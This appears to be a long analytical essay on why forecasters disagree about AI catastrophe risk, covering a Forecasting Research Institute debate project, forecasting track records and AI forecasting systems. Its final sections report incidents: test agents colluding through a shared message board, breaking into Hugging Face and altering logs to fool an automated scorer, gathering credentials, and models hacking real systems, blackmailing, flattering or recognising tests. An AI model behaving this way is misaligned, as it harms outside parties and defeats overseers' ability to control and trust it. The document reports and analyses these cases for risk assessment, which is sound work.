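Alexander objected on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that many participants had never met the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months spent partly on other subjects wasn't long enough to absorb them. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organizers asked people to concentrate on at least 15. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament. Many of the others suspected that recent progress was hype, and he wasn't prepared to explain why he disagreed.

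McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of causation, and they began to think the problem might be solvable. But removing one objection does little to change a forecast when several others each seem sufficient, and McCluskey suspected that this person had other doubts the two of them never got round to discussing.

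People with the most extreme views may also have stayed away. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and he suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours on forecasts.

### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject, the risk from AI. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

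Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this could be humanity's most important century, and most of them questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They tried to summarize each other's views and find questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

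| Forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Worried group, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the sceptics' median forecast and the worried group's was 8.4 doublings of the odds at the start of the project and 7.7 at the end. The project tested whether argument moves people with near-zero forecasts. It couldn't test this for people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, because no worried participant began above 65%.

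Five sceptics raised their forecasts during the project and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Six worried participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but few of the six credited the debate. Three said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing what the project defined as a catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason.

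One of the three who mentioned governments had clearly overlooked a safeguard. They "did not really include" regulation in their original model, and thinking harder about it lowered their forecast from 21% to 18%. Another went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made a slowdown look more achievable.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the groups hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, that they expected different things to happen by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they saw the world differently in general. They found moderate evidence against the first. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written about itself. Karger said people who had spent 1,000 hours might have agreed, but he saw no evidence of it.

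A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the worried group's list left out its opening claim, that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because treating survival as the outcome that needs many steps is one way to reach a very high forecast of catastrophe. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

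### What would change their minds

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 cruxes, most of them about events that might happen by 2030. The institute turned the best into 33 questions, and later wrote fuller versions of a few. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. A yes would raise the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, and a no would lower the worried group's median forecast from 25% to about 23%. For a typical pair of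 one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of nearly 23 percentage points by only about one point.

Sceptics can expect to change their forecasts only slightly without being stubborn. A consistent forecaster's current estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to that average. Anyone who says 0.1% but expects to be persuaded of a much higher figure should raise their forecast now.

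Different kinds of evidence would also change the two groups' forecasts. A theoretical solution to alignment, approved by experts chosen by the worried group, would cut that group's median from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics would respond to actual harm. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median would rise to 1.3%, 13 times their original figure.

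On some questions, people disagreed about whether the same event would raise or lower their forecasts. Ten of the 22 said they would consider catastrophe more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight said less likely and four said neither. Some thought such growth would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

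Only 11 people on each side gave these answers, and most spent about ten minutes on each question. Many of the rankings could easily change with a different sample. Participants were also only saying how they would react, which is easier than actually reacting that way. One sceptic had already listed reasons why a yes from METR might not matter, including that the systems might only barely have the abilities.

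### A disagreement about this century

The forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
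| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The medians in each column don't add up exactly, because a different person can be in the middle on each question. Even before 2100, the worried group's figure is less than five times the sceptics', compared with 167 times for existential catastrophe. Much of the sceptics' 7.6% probably reflects worlds where people survive but live badly. The sceptics gave a 4% chance to a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI, twice the worried group's figure.

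The two groups still disagreed strongly about mass death. The worried group's median forecast was a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics' was 1%. So their dispute wasn't only about whether a few people would survive on remote islands.

People often cite the 0.12% as the considered view of superforecasters who have heard the arguments, but one participant has since complained that this misreads the project. The participant said many of the sceptics thought AI might be the most important thing happening in the world and doubted only that it would literally wipe people out. The participant gave extinction less than 5% and doom more broadly 20% to 30%. The project's definition did go beyond extinction, but it excluded futures in which AI systems permanently took control and kept billions of people alive. Several sceptics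 disliked being called sceptics at the time, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The institute had also chosen these superforecasters because they were sceptical, so they don't represent superforecasters in general. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance of extinction alone at 0.38%, three times the sceptics' figure for extinction and collapse combined.

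The same participant guessed that the sceptics would give higher forecasts now, after several more years of progress. Astral Codex Ten says that when the institute called back a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, most didn't want to change their forecasts. Later events seem to have had more effect. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups on its panel raised their expectations of how much AI would affect society by 2040 between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. A large effect needn't be a catastrophe, but sceptics who expected AI to change the world slowly have less reason for confidence if the world changes quickly.

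### A short reading and an evening lecture

Most people who dismiss the danger haven't spent 80 hours on it, so ignorance might explain their forecasts even if it doesn't explain those of the 11 sceptics. Field favors this explanation for machine-learning researchers. In the survey, those more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

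A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who learn these terms at work and were already worried. Experts with an interest in AI safety may also have been more likely to answer.

Field's survey included an experiment that avoids part of this problem. Each person read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction. People became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had no more effect than the WIRED article. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could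 have missed a moderate effect. The result still counts against the idea that a five-minute explanation of the danger would alarm researchers.

Soares had more success in an hour at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked with Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, for 35 minutes before taking questions. Kestin raised objections, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares asked the audience for forecasts before and after the event. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the mean forecast of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their forecasts, six lowered theirs and 54 made no change.

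| How much people said they already knew | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is what we should expect if new arguments move people mainly the first time they hear them. But it doesn't show that ignorance had been keeping the newcomers' forecasts too low. Before the talk, unlike in Field's survey, newcomers gave about the same forecasts as people who knew a lot. Afterwards, newcomers gave higher forecasts than the better-informed people and had gained the most confidence in their answers.

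About 180 people came to hear Soares, but the results include only half of them. Few were likely to be firm sceptics, since they had chosen to come. Some may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to him, even though the poll was anonymous. Kestin and Soares did not poll them again a month later and had no comparison group that heard, say, a lecture by LeCun. An equally good speaker on the other side might have lowered the same newcomers' forecasts.

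### Why informed people stay where they are

The 11 sceptics are strong evidence that a person can know the arguments for catastrophe well and still give a near-zero forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding than the ability to summarize an argument, perhaps one that takes longer to reach. A sceptic might list every failure mode correctly and still be unable to imagine any of them happening. But if neither 80 hours of study nor an accurate summary counts as knowing about a danger, it is very hard to test whether sceptics lack imagination.

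The sceptics may have kept their forecasts because the arguments were weak. Another commenter on the institute's summary thinks that if an argument fails to persuade a group of smart people chosen for their good predictions, that is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. The commenter adds that the worried group had more reason to be biased, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising their forecast to 2%.

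The sceptics' arguments did hardly better. Three of the six participants who lowered their forecasts cited how governments and the public were responding to AI, not anything the sceptics had argued. The sceptics had no obvious claim to better judgment. Several of the worried participants also had strong public records of accurate short-range forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts in the tournament were about equally accurate on near-term questions.

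Karger thinks the evidence suggests that the two groups disagree because they have different long-run expectations and different worldviews. For example, the worried group gave more weight to long theoretical arguments than the sceptics did. One reader objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the worried group also trusts such arguments about other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Rosenberg and colleagues want to test this by studying other debates, which could also show whether the sceptics distrust theory in general or only when it leads to alarming conclusions.

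The evidence about motive comes mainly from whose opinions people said they would follow. For the sceptics, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the sceptics' own median would rise from 0.1% to 1%. For the worried group, the most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say they had halved their forecasts of catastrophe. That would lower the group's median from 25% to 6%, proportionally a bigger fall than the researchers' own. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the same question said the researchers' change of mind wouldn't affect them at all, and one explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

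This could be loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it is more likely to be sensible, because people whose judgment you trust have probably learned something when they change their minds. But each side mostly trusts people who already agree with it. The worried group would give some weight to a change of mind among superforecasters, while the sceptics would give almost none to one among alignment researchers.

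If each group had considered the other as reliable as itself, both could have moved to a forecast of about 1.8%, the midpoint between their starting medians when measured in odds. The sceptics would have had to multiply their forecast by 18 and the worried group to divide theirs by 14. After eight weeks of listening to each other, the sceptics had multiplied theirs by 1.2 and the worried group had divided theirs by 1.25.

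## Whether forecasting records favour either extreme

A clearly better forecasting record on one side might have brought the sceptics and the worried group closer together. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with participants' 2022 forecasts.

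Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each had given to the results AI achieved on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
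| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If these four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But they are not independent, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong on all four. Counted as one piece of evidence, the results favour the experts' view by between two and four to one.

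The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

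Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's members typically beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suit such rules. The no-change rule would also put the chance of extinction at zero, and that forecast would score perfectly whenever anyone was alive to check it.

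### What the missing correlation means

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had given higher or lower forecasts of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores give no reason to consider 0.1% more credible than 10%, or the reverse.

The new results weaken one argument for the lower figures. In 2023 *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* preferred the superforecasters' estimates to the experts', partly because of "some scant evidence" about the two groups' track records. The new results do not affect its two other reasons, which were that people with high risk forecasts showed signs of general pessimism and that people with low ones were better at predicting what other participants would say. The second reason seems weak, because predicting other people's opinions is a different skill from predicting what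 AI will do.

 A person who simply sides with the majority could be good at the first and hopeless at the second.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill and risk forecasts are unrelated, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation were 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected real skill. The correlation we should expect to see would then be

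0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

With 169 people, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.08 in either direction, so a study of this size could easily miss the effect. The tournament is even less informative about near-certain forecasts, since very few of its participants put the probability of extinction from AI above 37%.

### Whether short-range skill lasts

Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts are hard to check because many are too vague to score and others depend on information nobody can now obtain. Those that people have scored did badly. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and colleagues in which 38% to 39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did.

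The most relevant test is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster at longer ranges on the subject where specialists had no short-range advantage. This is some evidence that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer ranges, at least within one subject.

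However, Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose kinds of change with a base rate between 5% and 25% over 25 years, and nobody knows a base rate for AI catastrophe. They also warn that their samples were small and their forecasters rushed. The specialists' advantage grew when they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. One rare event could therefore have changed which forecasters looked better, and the dispute about extinction is entirely about one rare event.

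### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The tournament's forecasts date from before ChatGPT, so their errors might be out of date. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, examined newer forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

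| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| $90 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
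| AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most people on the two tests. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, so this evidence is less systematic than the tournament's scoring. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. So far, the sceptics' belief that society changes slowly has held up much better than their belief that AI changes slowly.

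Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have raised their expectations of AI's impact by almost twice as much as the experts have. Their median forecast is now that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

### How much a surprise should matter

Someone who underestimated AI's abilities should probably raise their forecast of catastrophe, but the size of the change depends on how dangerous they think rapid progress would be. Let *w* be the probability of rapid progress, *r* the risk of catastrophe if progress is rapid and *s* the risk if it is slow. The overall forecast is

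*w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *s*

Suppose a sceptic starts with *w* at 5% and *s* at 0.1%, then sees results that are ten times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. The chance of rapid progress rises from 5% to 34%.

| Risk if progress is rapid | Forecast before the surprise | Forecast after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.41% |
| 10% | 0.60% | 3.5% |

The same evidence barely changes the first sceptic's forecast but raises the third's well above near zero. Evidence about the speed of progress alone can never raise a forecast above *r*, so it can't bring any of these people to Yudkowsky's forecast.

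The 11 sceptics in the 2023 project resemble the first row. Their median forecasts were a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance that AI outperforms people at nearly all mental work by 2100. Someone who held both beliefs would put the risk given such AI at no more than 0.12% ÷ 0.9, or about 0.13%. Learning that such AI was certain to arrive this century would therefore hardly change their forecast, though it might change if they learned that the AI would arrive much sooner or more abruptly than they expected.

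### What the current panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has directly estimated the effect of rapid AI progress. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under slow and rapid progress, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median expert's overall answers.

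| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The forecast risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario for both 2050 and 2100. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before a larger one killed so many people.

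This event would kill more than 800 million people but could leave more than seven billion alive, so it need not mean extinction. Hadshar reports that in 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100, between five and six times their 0.38% for extinction. If the same ratio applied to LEAP's experts, their 5% would imply about a 0.9% chance of extinction, though this is only a rough conversion between different groups. The LEAP figure also leaves out a permanent loss of control that most people survive, so a person's p(doom) could be higher than their answer to this question.

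People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely can still expect AI to do serious harm. The median superforecaster on the panel gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, higher than the experts' 62%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031, so this question may help test their judgment fairly soon.

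### The records of well-known forecasters

In Yudkowsky's best dated forecast, made in early 2022, he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano gave it 8%, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI succeeded, so Yudkowsky had assigned the correct outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did and about seven times the probability the superforecasters did. However, Christiano had cautioned in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that "neither of us really has thought carefully about this question". According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the systems solved, out of six, were no harder than ones AI could already do. Yudkowsky's record therefore includes this modest success and a failed prediction about nanotechnology.

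Kokotajlo, who puts the chance of extinction at about 80%, has a better record on AI progress. Todd reports an estimate from Kokotajlo's own organization that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

People with middling forecasts of catastrophe have overestimated how fast AI would progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four of five settled predictions as failures, including Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

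Among those who doubt the danger, Marcus called a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy", but the advances in mathematics that Schmidt predicted followed about a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has not yet been proved wrong. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, although the professionals had led by 20 points per question a year earlier. LeCun's claim that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence is hard to score because it has no deadline.

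On balance, people who expected rapid progress have the better record on AI's abilities. That supports one premise of the case for catastrophe, but none of these predictions tested whether a superintelligence would have deadly aims or whether people would stop it.

### Forecasts made by AI systems

If AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals, they might help settle the dispute. Tetlock's project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), collects forecasts from the four highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. At its launch in September 2026 these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The project repeats this every week and publishes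 the median.

On 10 September, the median forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two are more than twice the LEAP experts' figures. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Harford's figure of under 5% for 2050 may come from a different week.

These forecasts aren't fully independent of human ones. The models learned from human writing and can look up what experts think, so they may share the experts' mistakes. Two companies made all four models, which could introduce other errors.

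Good results on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that people have tested AI forecasting systems heavily on elections and wars in the coming year, but have much less data on long-term and very strange events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (what will happen if something else does) than on ordinary ones. Questions about cause and effect are harder still to score, because researchers cannot rerun history. The institute is therefore experimenting with a computer strategy game, which researchers can replay from the same point after changing one thing.

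Forecasters have also struggled to predict AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If AIRO's models still underestimate progress, their risk forecasts are probably too low. When the forecasts were conditioned on capabilities six months later being at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the median forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%. But this correction is a conditional forecast, a type AI systems did worse on in the institute's test.

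## Whether the behaviour of AI systems has favoured either extreme

Test scores and revenue show how capable AI systems have become, but not what they would do with more power. The sceptics in the 2023 project run by Rosenberg and colleagues said their median forecast of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR or a similar group found that AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

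### How far AI systems have met the sceptics' test

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the agents they used internally. METR examined whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, in which they would keep running without the company's knowledge or permission. According to a summary, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it robust. METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

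The attack on Hugging Face came a few months later, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. These agents looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

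This effort gained them nothing because, as OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat. OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot".

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, since agents with many different tasks sought the same things. It would be stronger evidence if the agents had had unrelated aims, but they were all trying to pass the same test. Wijk and colleagues also didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful, which is what matters most for a forecast of extinction. They had only six days, and they relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to read the records.

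The agents acquired resources, but OpenAI noticed the activity, stopped the test runs and quarantined the model mainly responsible. So nobody has yet shown that AI systems can avoid shutdown, and the sceptics' test remains unmet. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a compatible conclusion about Anthropic's models. They agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They based this on Anthropic's own internal report. If they are right, the main protection will weaken as the models improve.

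The sceptics had given METR's finding only a 1% chance by the end of 2030, which now looks too low. Suppose a sceptic raises that chance to 50% and keeps the rest of their 2023 answers. The forecast of catastrophe would be 1% if the finding comes and about 0.09% if it doesn't, so it should now be

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.09% ≈ 0.55%

This is more than five times the original forecast but still near zero.

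### Whether people noticed

Sceptics rely heavily on people noticing trouble and responding, and OpenAI had a chance to do both during the attack. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the activity was. Their repairs happened to wipe the agents' message board, and by 8 July agents had built a new one. A security alert led OpenAI to uncover the activity on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

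The agents were not trying to hide from people. Some altered the records of their actions, but in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. A system trying to deceive OpenAI's staff might have gone undiscovered for longer.

OpenAI responded more quickly once it understood what had happened. It delayed its most advanced training runs and spent more on monitoring the agents' reasoning. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on rogue AI, where METR's president told senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). These responses fit the sceptics' prediction that early harm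 would provoke a response.

### How rare serious misbehaviour is

Most AI systems do what people ask most of the time. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use them every day, often in situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever find one plotting to kill everyone.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems, and nothing else as severe. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction to reach data that cost money. Anthropic considers the effects of these milder actions minimal.

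The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found misbehaviour far more often in one set of tests. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

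| What the investigators counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wide search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Transcripts that the first stage of that search flagged | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Hacking tests in Anthropic's original search | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |

The nine AISI cases varied in severity, so the bottom row isn't strictly comparable with the others. But much of the difference between the rows comes from how much opportunity the models had. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no chance to break into anything, while AISI's tests gave a model skilled at hacking an open internet connection. The top row is therefore weak evidence of what the same models would do with more power, as the bottom row is of how models behave in ordinary use.

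Even a very low rate can produce many incidents. If a million agents each completed a thousand tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 120 million would mean about eight serious incidents a day. Eight separate break-ins a day would be a large security problem but would not amount to a takeover.

### What good behaviour shows

Barnett and colleagues' best evidence for safety is that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Some people who worry about catastrophe agree that current models behave well. Hubinger, writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), called most of them "pretty well aligned". He thought that choosing whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, his favourite, or those of an ordinary person would be a close call. But he remained very worried about future models, and ten months later he gave his forecast of more than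 10%.

His position is consistent if good behaviour in weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence because its developers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that this argument would undermine any evidence of good character. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot we should assume the coworker is being generous.

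We trust a colleague not to poison the office partly because we know from long experience that hardly anyone does. We have no such experience of superintelligent systems. A colleague also usually cannot tell when they are being tested, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

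The newest evidence is also hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, which would be reassuring, or they may have recognized that they were being tested, which would make the improvement almost worthless as evidence. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that models may just have learned to do well on the existing tests.

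### Alien or human

Before the 2026 incidents, Yudkowsky and Soares had listed six kinds of AI misbehaviour that they thought "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". They included blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on programming tasks, flattery by ChatGPT and antisemitic posts by Grok. Barnett and colleagues replied that all of this is recognizably human, since people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and express antisemitism. They considered the list better evidence for "human drives", and added that such behaviour is rare in AI systems, as it is in people.

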